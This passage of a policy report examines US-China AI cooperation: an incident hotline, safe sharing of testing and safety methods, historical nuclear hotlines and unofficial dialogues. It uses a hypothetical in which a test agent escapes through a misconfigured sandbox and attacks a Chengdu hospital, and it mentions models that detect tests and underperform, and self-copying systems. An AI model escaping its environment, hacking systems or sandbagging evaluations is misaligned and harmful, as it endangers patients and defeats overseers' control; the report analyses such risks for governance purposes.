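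The two governments also have to decide whose incidents the channel would cover. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a wider version, in which each side would also warn of rogue AI systems that it detected anywhere in the world. That version would cover a model from a third country or a stolen copy of a model. Each side would also have to reveal how much it can see of other people's networks, which intelligence agencies dislike doing.

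### Finding someone to send it

Neither government has named an office to run the hotline. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the talks, but neither the US Treasury nor a vice premier's staff normally handles cyber emergencies. 王智远 notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the hotline was still a concept, and that China's foreign ministry referred a question about it to "the competent department" without saying which one.

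Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. One American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models. Its staff would understand an agent's logs, but they do not staff a crisis desk overnight. The channel also needs a permanent office more than a well-known official, because officials can be replaced. In November, Trump replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

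The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline, set up in 1998, and a military telephone link, added in 2008. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* explains why neither would be adequate for AI incidents. The military link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and the people at either end lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means. The two sides also have no shared definitions to help them interpret an unclear message.

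*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes making the warning channel part of a standing body. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian. They would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, write the notification procedure and review incidents afterwards. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* raises the problem that the official plans give the private sector no role, even though developers hold most of the evidence. Including companies in the subgroups would help with this.

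Washington may not want a body this large. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A small staffed desk in each capital would be easier to approve and could start sooner.

The line would also have to keep working during the incident. If an AI agent has broken into government networks, an email on the same networks might never arrive, or the agent might read it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient communications system for preventing conflict. An AI channel would need to be similarly independent of ordinary networks.

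### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an agent's hacking skills on a simulated company network. Someone has configured the test badly, and the agent finds a route to the internet. It breaks into a hospital in Chengdu and locks the staff out of patient records.

The hospital finds out first. Chinese rules give it one to four hours to report a serious incident, depending on how the authorities classify the hospital, so Beijing may hear of the failure the same morning. Investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States. The attacker's speed and skill are consistent with either an escaped agent or an American intelligence agency. The developer may still think its test is going well. Once it finds out, California's law gives it up to 24 hours to report if patients are in danger and 15 days if they are not. If nobody is hurt, it may have no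 duty to report.

Beijing could spend a day or more deciding how to respond before anyone in Washington knew that an American model was involved. The delay would come from incident reporting within the United States, so a faster hotline would not shorten it.

Suppose the developer calls Washington within the hour and officials decide to warn Beijing. A useful message would give the time the agent escaped, the addresses it used, the accounts it took over and the instructions it had received. It would state whether the developer had shut the agent down and whether any copies or stolen passwords remained. It would also name an engineer whom the hospital's technicians could call.

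Beijing can use a dedicated line and agreed codes to confirm that the message came from Washington. Confirming that the message is true is much harder, and how well Beijing can do it depends on what caused the attack.

| Cause | What Washington could tell Beijing | What Beijing could check | Why Beijing might doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident during a test | Which agent escaped, when and how, and that the developer has stopped it | Whether the times and addresses match the hospital's records | An intelligence agency could use the same story as cover |
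| Criminal using an American model | What the developer knows about the customer, and whether it has closed the account | Whether American police investigate and make an arrest | States sometimes work through criminals, and police hold back evidence |
| American government operation | Probably nothing, or a denial | Only what its own investigators find | A government that ordered the attack has a strong motive to lie |

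A warning about an accident is most believable if it arrives before Beijing has traced the attack. Washington would then be admitting fault while it might still escape notice, which a government running a secret operation would rarely do. Details that the hospital can match to its own records also help. The end of the attack is weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone in the United States could stop the agent, and a spy agency running it could do that too.

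The two governments' interests are also closest on accidents. Neither wants its own companies' AI agents to attack foreign hospitals by mistake. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to China shortly before the May summit on which they raised loss of control over AI as a danger to both countries.

When a criminal misuses a model, how much the developer can help depends largely on how users access the model. If the criminal used a closed model through the developer's service, the developer has records and can close the account. If the model has downloadable weights, as most leading Chinese models do, the developer may learn nothing. If someone used such a model to attack a hospital in Ohio, Beijing might truthfully tell Washington that neither it nor the developer knew anything. American officials could easily mistake that for a refusal to help.

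A state attack is the hardest case to deal with. The officials who run the line may not know about their own country's secret operations, so they could honestly send a denial that turned out to be false. The other side would then have less reason to believe their next message. Sisson has proposed that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. If both governments followed this rule, an autonomous attack on a major hospital would be more likely to be an accident, though neither side could check that the other was complying.

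Whatever the cause, Beijing's first reply should only confirm that the message arrived. Its technicians can then disconnect the hospital and block the agent's addresses without deciding who was to blame. A decision to retaliate can wait until the hospital has compared records with the developer. Jiang warns, however, that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. A warning that takes ten minutes to translate would come too late for a defensive system that strikes back in seconds, so the channel can prevent escalation only if both sides let people, not automated systems, decide whether to counter-attack.

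The evidence that makes a warning convincing can also reveal secrets. Chinese specialists might learn from full logs how the American agent got in, and Americans might learn from the hospital's records how a Chinese network is defended. Triolo thinks such a channel could stay useful when tensions rise, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could begin by exchanging only addresses, times and the passwords that need changing, and leave methods for a later review.

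### Which earlier channels worked

Before the 1963 hotline, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave urgent messages to a telegraph messenger and hoped he would go straight to the telegraph office, as the ambassador later recalled in a passage Ruhl quotes. The hotline replaced this arrangement with a direct teletype link. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour. Written messages gave leaders time to think and left less room for mistranslation than a telephone call.

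The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet ships nearby could have mistaken the aircraft for an attack on Egypt, Moscow's ally. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain where they were going and why, and the Soviet premier replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. An AI warning would have to do something similar. Washington explained an alarming event that the other side could see, and Soviet crews could watch whether the aircraft did what Johnson had said.

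The same line worked less well after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979. Leonid Brezhnev told President Jimmy Carter over the hotline that the Afghan government had invited them, and Carter publicly called the explanation false. The message was genuine and arrived promptly, but it did nothing to build trust. Ruhl notes that hotlines in general are hard to judge, because most of the messages are secret and nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without the line.

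In 1971 the two superpowers added rules on when to use it. They promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that might cause a war, and to do everything possible to make the weapon harmless. They also agreed to give notice of certain missile launches, and each side could ask the other for information about an unexplained nuclear incident. Ruhl proposes a similar agreement for AI, with advance notice of major training runs and new military systems. The right to ask questions may be the most useful part to copy, because it covers cases like the Chinese ship, where the side about to act doesn't know it is mistaken.

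The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with more ordinary dangers. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, pointing guns and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to signal their manoeuvres and to give notice of dangerous exercises. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both sides met every year to go through them. Serious incidents became less common but did not end. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

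Historians usually give much of the credit to the annual meetings. Naval officers ran them, mostly out of public view, and the meetings continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. Both navies operated around the world and had an equal interest in not losing ships. The rules also dealt with behaviour that a captain could see from the bridge. AI agents are harder to observe, so the agreement's meetings would be easier to copy than its rules.

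The record with China is worse. According to Logogram, calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again in 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan Island. The collision killed the Chinese pilot, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for nearly two weeks. The military link also went unused in August 2022, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China's defence ministry said it refused a call about the balloon because Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

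The telephones worked, so better equipment would not have changed the outcome. Beijing had political reasons to stay silent. Each time, the two governments were already in a public dispute, and answering could have looked like accepting the American version of events. Silence also gave Chinese leaders time to agree on a position and let them show displeasure without risking much. An AI incident that hurt people in China would give Beijing the same reasons to stay silent, particularly if the news broke before the warning arrived.

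In at least one counterexample, American officials learned in 2020 that China's military feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the military link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Nobody had died and the two sides weren't publicly arguing over blame, so the Chinese general could listen without conceding anything. A warning about an escaped AI agent that had not yet done damage would be similarly easy to accept, which is another reason to report early.

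A more recent model for the channel is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren take it as evidence that Washington and Beijing can sustain regular, narrow talks that are useful to both. But China cancelled the maritime talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Regular meetings seem to have survived political shocks better between Washington and Moscow than between Washington and Beijing.

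Even so, practice before a crisis is the feature of the successful channels that the two governments could copy most easily. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this case in *Before the first AI crisis*, calling for "a habit of talking". The two offices could begin with daily test messages, then send each other reports on incidents that are already public, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. Messages would then be routine, and neither side would lose face by answering. They could also agree to acknowledge every warning within an hour, on the understanding that replying does not mean accepting the sender's account. That would remove one of Beijing's reasons for not answering the telephone.

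## What technical knowledge can rivals share safely?

A warning channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. In late November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that Washington and Beijing should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent has moved in the same direction. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he told CNBC in September that he wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. In his November speech, he added an exchange of methods for testing models before release.

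Knowledge that makes a rival's AI safer may also make it more capable, or may expose the sharing country's secrets. For example, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to stop models from giving harmful answers. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes it towards the kind that get higher ratings. The same method makes a model more useful to customers. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that the method can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology as easily as to respect freedom and equality.

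American and Chinese researchers already share a good deal of knowledge without government help. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that they work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' main foreign partner, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Official talks therefore matter mainly for knowledge that developers and governments have not published.

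### Four ways that sharing can go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues judge each area of safety research by four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. It might help the rival more than the country that shares. It might reveal secrets outside AI, since researchers need to know where a power grid is weak to estimate how badly an AI system could damage it. It might also let a partner do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

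They apply these risks to four areas in which researchers or governments have proposed cooperation.

| Area | What rivals would work on | What could go wrong | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about chips or security systems, or a partner builds in a way to cheat | Check only agreed claims, develop the tools in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws |
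| Shared protocols | Written procedures for assessing risks, reporting incidents or guarding weights | One side steers the standard towards its own companies' interests | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | Software and computers for safety research | A partner uses them to build stronger AI, or tampers with them | Share general testing software and keep national systems out of it |
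| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Testing techniques improve the rival's models, or the test questions reveal secrets | Start with subjects such as bias and false content |

Rivals can work together on verification fairly safely because it starts from a claim that one party has already made. Finding out what data a rival used to train a model would be intrusive, but checking that the model was trained on a dataset the rival has named reveals much less. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The comparison fits some methods less well. To design a tamper-proof monitor for AI chips, engineers would have to understand the chips in detail, and chips are the technology that the US government guards most closely.

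Shared protocols are also fairly safe because they codify what both sides already know, so neither has to reveal anything new. The political danger is that governments and companies try to write standards that suit them. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Chinese companies that pushed their preferred standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but regard such misuse as the exception.

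They ranked the areas by risk alone and did not try to measure the benefits of cooperating in each. They warn against reading the ranking as advice to avoid joint work on evaluations or infrastructure. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, so the list probably reflects Western governments' worries better than Beijing's.

The safest exchanges may also be the least informative. A shared procedure for writing risk reports, for example, would not reveal whether either government was close to building something catastrophic. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and keep each other informed about the capabilities of their internal systems, so that each could judge this for itself. But a list of data centres would also identify targets, and an honest update on unreleased models would show a rival how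 far behind it was, so neither government is likely to begin with these disclosures.

### Where American and Chinese priorities overlap

An exchange also needs a subject that both sides care about. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for such subjects in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read each document line by line in its original language and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each covered. Two of the researchers then rated the overlap on every topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

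They found strong overlap on the risks of unreliable systems and of telling users too little about how a system works. On governance, both countries' documents favoured using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, experts and officials together. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias, model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. It was weak on privacy, liability and formal risk assessment.

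"Moderate" covers some large differences. In American documents, the question was how much a model would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, compared with what that person could find on the internet. A benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. One 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not. Both sides wanted to prevent the theft of model weights, which is one reason Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that officials discuss keeping advanced AI away from non-state groups.

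The evidence is now old, since Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from the Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Thirteen of the 16 company documents were Chinese. The researchers also did not run the usual statistical check on whether different readers would sort the passages the same way. The study is a fair guide to what the two countries were willing to put in writing for their own publics in 2024, but a weaker guide to what Bessent and He Lifeng would discuss today.

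The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which Singapore's government first sponsored in 2025, is a more recent indication. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, which followed a meeting on May 18 and 19. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, and of the Chinese academy behind the benchmark. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell sat on the steering committee with Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, two of China's most prominent voices on AI. No contributor is listed with an American government affiliation.

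The 2026 edition names several "areas of mutual interest" in which rivals lose little by cooperating, such as verification, risk-management standards, some risk evaluations and the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable. It cites Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same customers but still share information about air safety. The edition's companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making its actions traceable. Chinese and American developers can compare how they apply these principles without discussing how they train their models.

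The Singapore document supports Bucknall's ranking less than it seems to, because it cites Bucknall's paper for its areas of mutual interest and lists Bucknall as a contributor. It does show that engineers from competing companies in both countries will put their names to a common research agenda. The claim that the parties would lose little or nothing through much of this sharing is too optimistic for the subjects that governments worry about most. For example, a good test of hacking ability is itself useful to an attacker.

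### Methods for testing models before release

For Bessent's exchange on testing, each government could share the list of dangers it wants developers to test for, the test procedure, and the result that should delay a release. It could also share the software that runs the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute already offers such software, called Inspect, as does Singapore's AI Verify Foundation with Project Moonshot. Two governments can use the same program without seeing each other's test questions.

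Washington would learn something useful from the list of dangers alone. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it themselves, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3, but they can't learn from this what its developer checked before publishing the weights. Beijing, by contrast, can read American developers' published safety policies but can't download their best models.

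Elicitation, meaning the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance, is the most sensitive part to share. Some years ago, researchers found that models solved many more problems when told to "think step by step". Evaluators adopted the instruction, and developers later wrote it into some of their products. A newer technique like this might improve a rival's models as soon as it was shared. Test questions are sensitive too. RAND warns that a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could help a developer train that ability, because it shows which changes to the model work.

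Circulating the questions would also make the test less reliable. A model trained on them can score well without having the skill. A model could also score below its ability, because some recent models detect tests and change their behaviour, and a widely shared test would probably be easier to detect.

The two sides could therefore exchange procedures and scoring rules but keep the questions and the best prompts private. The Singapore Consensus recommends that every evaluation report describe the version of the system, the task, the elicitation procedure and the standard for success. Rivals could describe their elicitation procedure by giving the number of hours spent and the kinds of tools used, without revealing the prompts. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early prototypes of secure environments that let testers run an evaluation while the test data stay private. Until such environments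 are mature, each government would have to take the other's results largely on trust.

### Data on past incidents

The hotline would carry news of an incident within hours, before anyone fully understood it. A second exchange could follow some weeks later, once the developer knew what went wrong. Each side would describe the type of system, the harm, the cause, the safeguard that failed and the fix. Engineers in the other country could then check whether their own agents had the same weakness.

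The two countries need common categories to compare such reports. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, because its standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents lets organisations understand one another during a crisis without arguing over terms. The agency's scale for nuclear events runs from one to seven. But governments rate their own accidents, and the first rating may be badly wrong. Japan put the Fukushima disaster at level four in March 2011 and raised it to seven a month later.

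AI incidents are harder to classify than reactor accidents. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody can tell how dangerous the situation is. He also suggests that the parties exchange plans for how each would respond to a given event. Experiments with climate games give a reason to do this, since players who do not know where the catastrophic threshold lies stop contributing to the common defence, even if they understand the danger and would prefer to cooperate. If Beijing knew which events would lead Washington to shut down a model, it would have less reason to assume that Washington would do nothing.

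These reports could leak the same secrets as the logs behind a hotline warning, and they may describe flaws that other organisations have not yet repaired. Waiting to share the reports until those flaws are fixed would remove much of the risk, because the details would then have lost most of their use to an attacker. Mengesha proposes a registry that makes scenarios widely available but restricts access to individual response plans. Washington and Beijing could similarly share categories and causes while keeping their technical logs private.

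The United States might gain more than China from sharing experience with incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still debating how to design it. Chinese regulators know which definitions companies misunderstand and what companies leave out of their reports. They can share that knowledge without discussing the models themselves.

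### Safeguards against weapons misuse

Neither government wants a terrorist group to use a chatbot to build a biological weapon. By mid-2026, several developers had reported that their tests could not rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and others were close to releasing similarly capable models with open weights.

Once anyone can download and retrain a model, its developer can no longer rely on refusing requests or closing accounts. Developers can instead remove weapons-related material from the data before training. The Singapore Consensus calls careful filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest for users to remove after release. American developers could explain to Chinese ones how they build such filters, how much filtering reduces the model's general ability, and how they test whether a determined user can teach the model what was filtered out.

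The filter's contents are risky to share because a precise list of the papers and gene sequences to remove would give a weapons maker a reading list. Studies of how much a model helps untrained people are also risky to share, because they identify the steps where amateurs fail. Anyone who knows exactly how a company detects dangerous requests will find it easier to word one that gets through.

Each country's biologists could instead compile their own list while the engineers exchange methods for applying it. Cryptography can sometimes protect the list. SecureDNA, a free service that checks orders for synthetic DNA against known hazards, hides the customer's order from the screener and the list of hazards from the customer. Yao, of Tsinghua University, and Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were among the cryptographers who worked on the design. SecureDNA handles DNA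 sequences, which a computer can compare exactly, while training data are much messier. Still, Chinese and American scientists have already built a safeguard together without publishing its most dangerous part, the list of hazards.

A method that removes weapons knowledge from training data can also remove political history, and this side effect is hard to avoid. China's developers already censor their models, so a better filter might add little to what they can do, but American officials would have to defend having supplied it.

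### The locks on nuclear warheads

Governments have had to decide before what technical knowledge to share with rivals. A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear warhead. President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American warheads in Europe in 1962. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because a warhead launched by a rogue Soviet officer would do as much damage as one launched on orders. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech in Michigan. The United States also shared basic designs with the Soviet Union.

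The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, a co-author of *Promising Topics*, studied this case and later ones in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the warheads. More complex devices require engineers on both sides to work together closely, and each side risks revealing sensitive information. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Ding's two conditions as the complexity of the technology and the trust between the parties.

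Later American governments were less willing to share the locks. By the 1990s engineers had built them deep into the weapons, and the Clinton administration decided against sharing the technology with China, partly because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. After September 11, 2001, the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal but again withheld the locks, partly to protect American secrets. RAND describes another reason, that Pakistan might keep its weapons closer to readiness if it felt surer of controlling them, and so raise the overall risk.

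RAND also stresses personal contact. American and Soviet experts had dealt with one another before, but the lack of similar contact with China and Pakistan made it harder to help them, even though conditions otherwise favoured sharing. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States and China did work together on nuclear science, power and civil safety after the political opening of the early 1970s, with China a latecomer eager to learn. The two countries' weapons laboratories began their own exchanges in the mid-1990s, which ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

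Cooperation later revived around the shared threat of terrorism. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford University's work with Chinese nuclear agencies from 2014 to 2020, which included security against nuclear and radiological terrorism as one of its main subjects. Rivalry has since derailed official contacts on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit, but American and Chinese experts still met in July 2026 at a training centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened ten years earlier.

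By Ding's test, the AI equivalents of the early locks are ideas that an engineer can explain in an afternoon, such as filtering training data or rating incidents on a common scale. Chip-based monitors and tests of the strongest hacking skills are closer to the later locks, because explaining them properly requires describing the underlying technology.

AI safety methods differ from warhead locks in two ways. Some of these methods also make a model more capable, whereas a better lock did not give the Soviet Union a more powerful bomb. Their use can also be easier to check. The United States could not inspect Soviet warheads to see whether anyone had fitted the locks, but if a Chinese developer filters its data and publishes the weights, American testers can download the model and try to extract what the filter was supposed to remove.

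### The charge of technology transfer

Critics of exchange suspect that "safety" will become a cover for transferring technology to China. Their evidence includes civil nuclear power. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China's nuclear industry owes much of its growth to systematically acquiring foreign technology, including through legal trade. Washington's accusation that Chinese companies copy American models by training on their outputs has strengthened this suspicion.

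RAND makes a technical version of the argument about mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings largely to find out whether the model is safe. A few discoveries in the field have inspired designs that run more efficiently but are no safer. Chinese developers need that efficiency because American export controls limit their supply of chips. RAND concedes that China's researchers would probably make most of these discoveries themselves in time, but a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if AI research speeds up.

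RAND also argues that safety advice could encourage riskier use even if nothing leaks. If American advice made Chinese AI more reliable, China's army might put it into weapons sooner, and the remaining faults could start a crisis. The United States withheld the locks from Pakistan out of the same fear, which applies even to exchanging protocols, although that looks harmless.

Supporters of sharing answer that withholding knowledge may be worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that whichever country first deploys an AI system far beyond human ability, everyone is safer if its developers know how to align it, or make it do what people intend. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to share alignment methods, as it did with the warhead locks. This argument is persuasive for methods that only reduce accidents, but it does not justify sharing those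 that also help developers build the dangerous system sooner. Researchers cannot always tell beforehand which kind they have.

RAND's compromise is to limit dialogue to risk-management procedures, incident reporting and the running of safety institutes, and to avoid technical methods. That would exclude most elicitation techniques and interpretability research, which seems right. It might also exclude training-data filters, but there is a good case for making an exception for them. The idea is already public, filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, and an unfiltered Chinese model could harm Americans too.

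The charge also assumes that all the useful knowledge is American. New Paradigms Forum complains that China expanded nuclear power faster than its regulators could handle. But in an interview with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, Ding called China's safety record in nuclear power and civil aviation remarkable and said that the country often leads the world on such measures. These claims can both be true, since an industry may have few accidents even when its regulators are strained. If Ding is right, American officials have something to ask for in return, starting with how Chinese regulators kept two dangerous, fast-growing industries safe.

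## What can unofficial meetings and small groups of states add?

American and Chinese experts outside government have met regularly to discuss AI and national security since October 2019, more than four years before officials from the two countries met in Geneva. Their meetings continued through the COVID-19 pandemic and two changes of American president, while the Geneva dialogue ended after one round. Small groups of allied governments have tested AI models together, which the United States and China have never publicly done. None of these groups can bind the United States and China to an agreement, so their value depends largely on whether officials use their work.

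### Why one unofficial dialogue has lasted

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* At a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, said the talks began after Brookings staff attending a Tsinghua forum in July 2019 approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the centre. The first round took place that October. Two private foundations have paid for the meetings, which the teams hold in third countries.

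Both sides kept sending largely the same people. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said dinners and side conversations had built personal relationships before the pandemic, which helped when the teams had to meet online. The two sides also agreed to keep the talks private and published nothing for the first few years, so nobody had to speak with a home audience in mind. Xiao said Tsinghua draws on a pool of nearly thirty experts who meet between rounds, so the Chinese side doesn't depend on any one person being available.

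The teams then compiled two parallel glossaries instead of negotiating shared definitions, so that each side could see what the other meant by a term. In Munich in February 2024 they discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". A year later, again in Munich, they proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher in the working group, said that a term such as "meaningful human control" was useful mainly for finding out why the two sides understood it differently. Officials could do the same with "control", used in the Lima statement, and "involved", which Bessent used after Shenzhen.

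The joint tasks were small. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on its understanding of the subject, and Meserole thought those on how AI systems fail had the most effect. They weakened the argument that Americans may as well cut corners because Chinese engineers don't understand the dangers and will rush ahead anyway.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, designed war games for the group. She wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident that could have come from either country, so that neither team had to defend its own government. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on mixed teams. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each side feared most.

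Governments also benefit from this arrangement. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former official who takes part in the dialogue, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that serving officials don't have time to study every issue at length. Unofficial groups can do that work, and governments can deny any connection with ideas they dislike. Both teams include people officials are likely to listen to. Colin Kahl, who has led the American side, was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden.

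Access of this kind did not help much in Geneva, even though the experts had been talking for four and a half years by then. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published a few weeks before the meeting, suggested topics for the officials, such as human oversight of military AI, cyberattacks on hospitals and dams, and the release of dangerous pathogens. Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar and former White House official who takes part in the unofficial talks, later called the meeting "shambolic" and said the delegations had arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

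Political quarrels also slowed the unofficial talks. Xiao said that new sanctions had made meetings harder and that the results were limited, and Hass recalled rounds in which the teams seemed to get nowhere, followed by sudden progress. The dialogue's survival is only modest evidence of its strength, because private meetings require very little from governments, and a government that gains nothing from them can ignore them.

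### What the experts propose for military AI

By April 2024 the two teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that people should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and should have appropriate oversight or control of AI-enabled weapons, though the word "appropriate" leaves most of the difficult questions unresolved.

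Members of both delegations later published more detailed ideas in a collection led by Sisson, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Kahl explained why limits on military AI would be hard to verify. An observer can't easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, and much of the relevant software also has civilian uses. Inspectors would need so much access that each side would suspect them of spying.

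Kahl therefore focused on steps that need little or no inspection. The two militaries could agree on categories for AI failures and notify each other of exercises involving drone swarms. They could also require a person to approve any use of weapons when their ships or aircraft meet in peacetime. Kahl also proposed ways to confirm that a voice or message on an official channel was not an AI-generated fake, which would be useful for the planned warning line. He would add a promise to the Lima commitment not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems.

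Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre objected to formulas about human control. He wrote that in many systems that supposedly keep a person in charge, the operator only gives formal approval and has little chance to intervene. He proposed that militaries keep detailed logs of AI errors and that the two countries rule out some military uses. These were the writers' own suggestions, and neither team adopted them as a joint position.

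Other unofficial groups cover subjects that officials avoid or have not yet discussed. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a closed meeting in Thailand, in the same month as the Geneva talks, at which American and Chinese experts were to discuss autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) described another group that agreed on recommendations to both governments in October 2025 after discussing semiconductors as well as AI. Its former officials and industry experts could at least discuss China's main complaint, the chip restrictions that Washington had refused to negotiate over in Geneva.

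### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) deal with a different danger, that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the series. Unlike the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, the scientists publish a statement after every meeting.

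IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* covers the first four meetings, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth. Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes further details of the first statement.

| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
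|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety; governments to be able to shut down any system, with all its copies, that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
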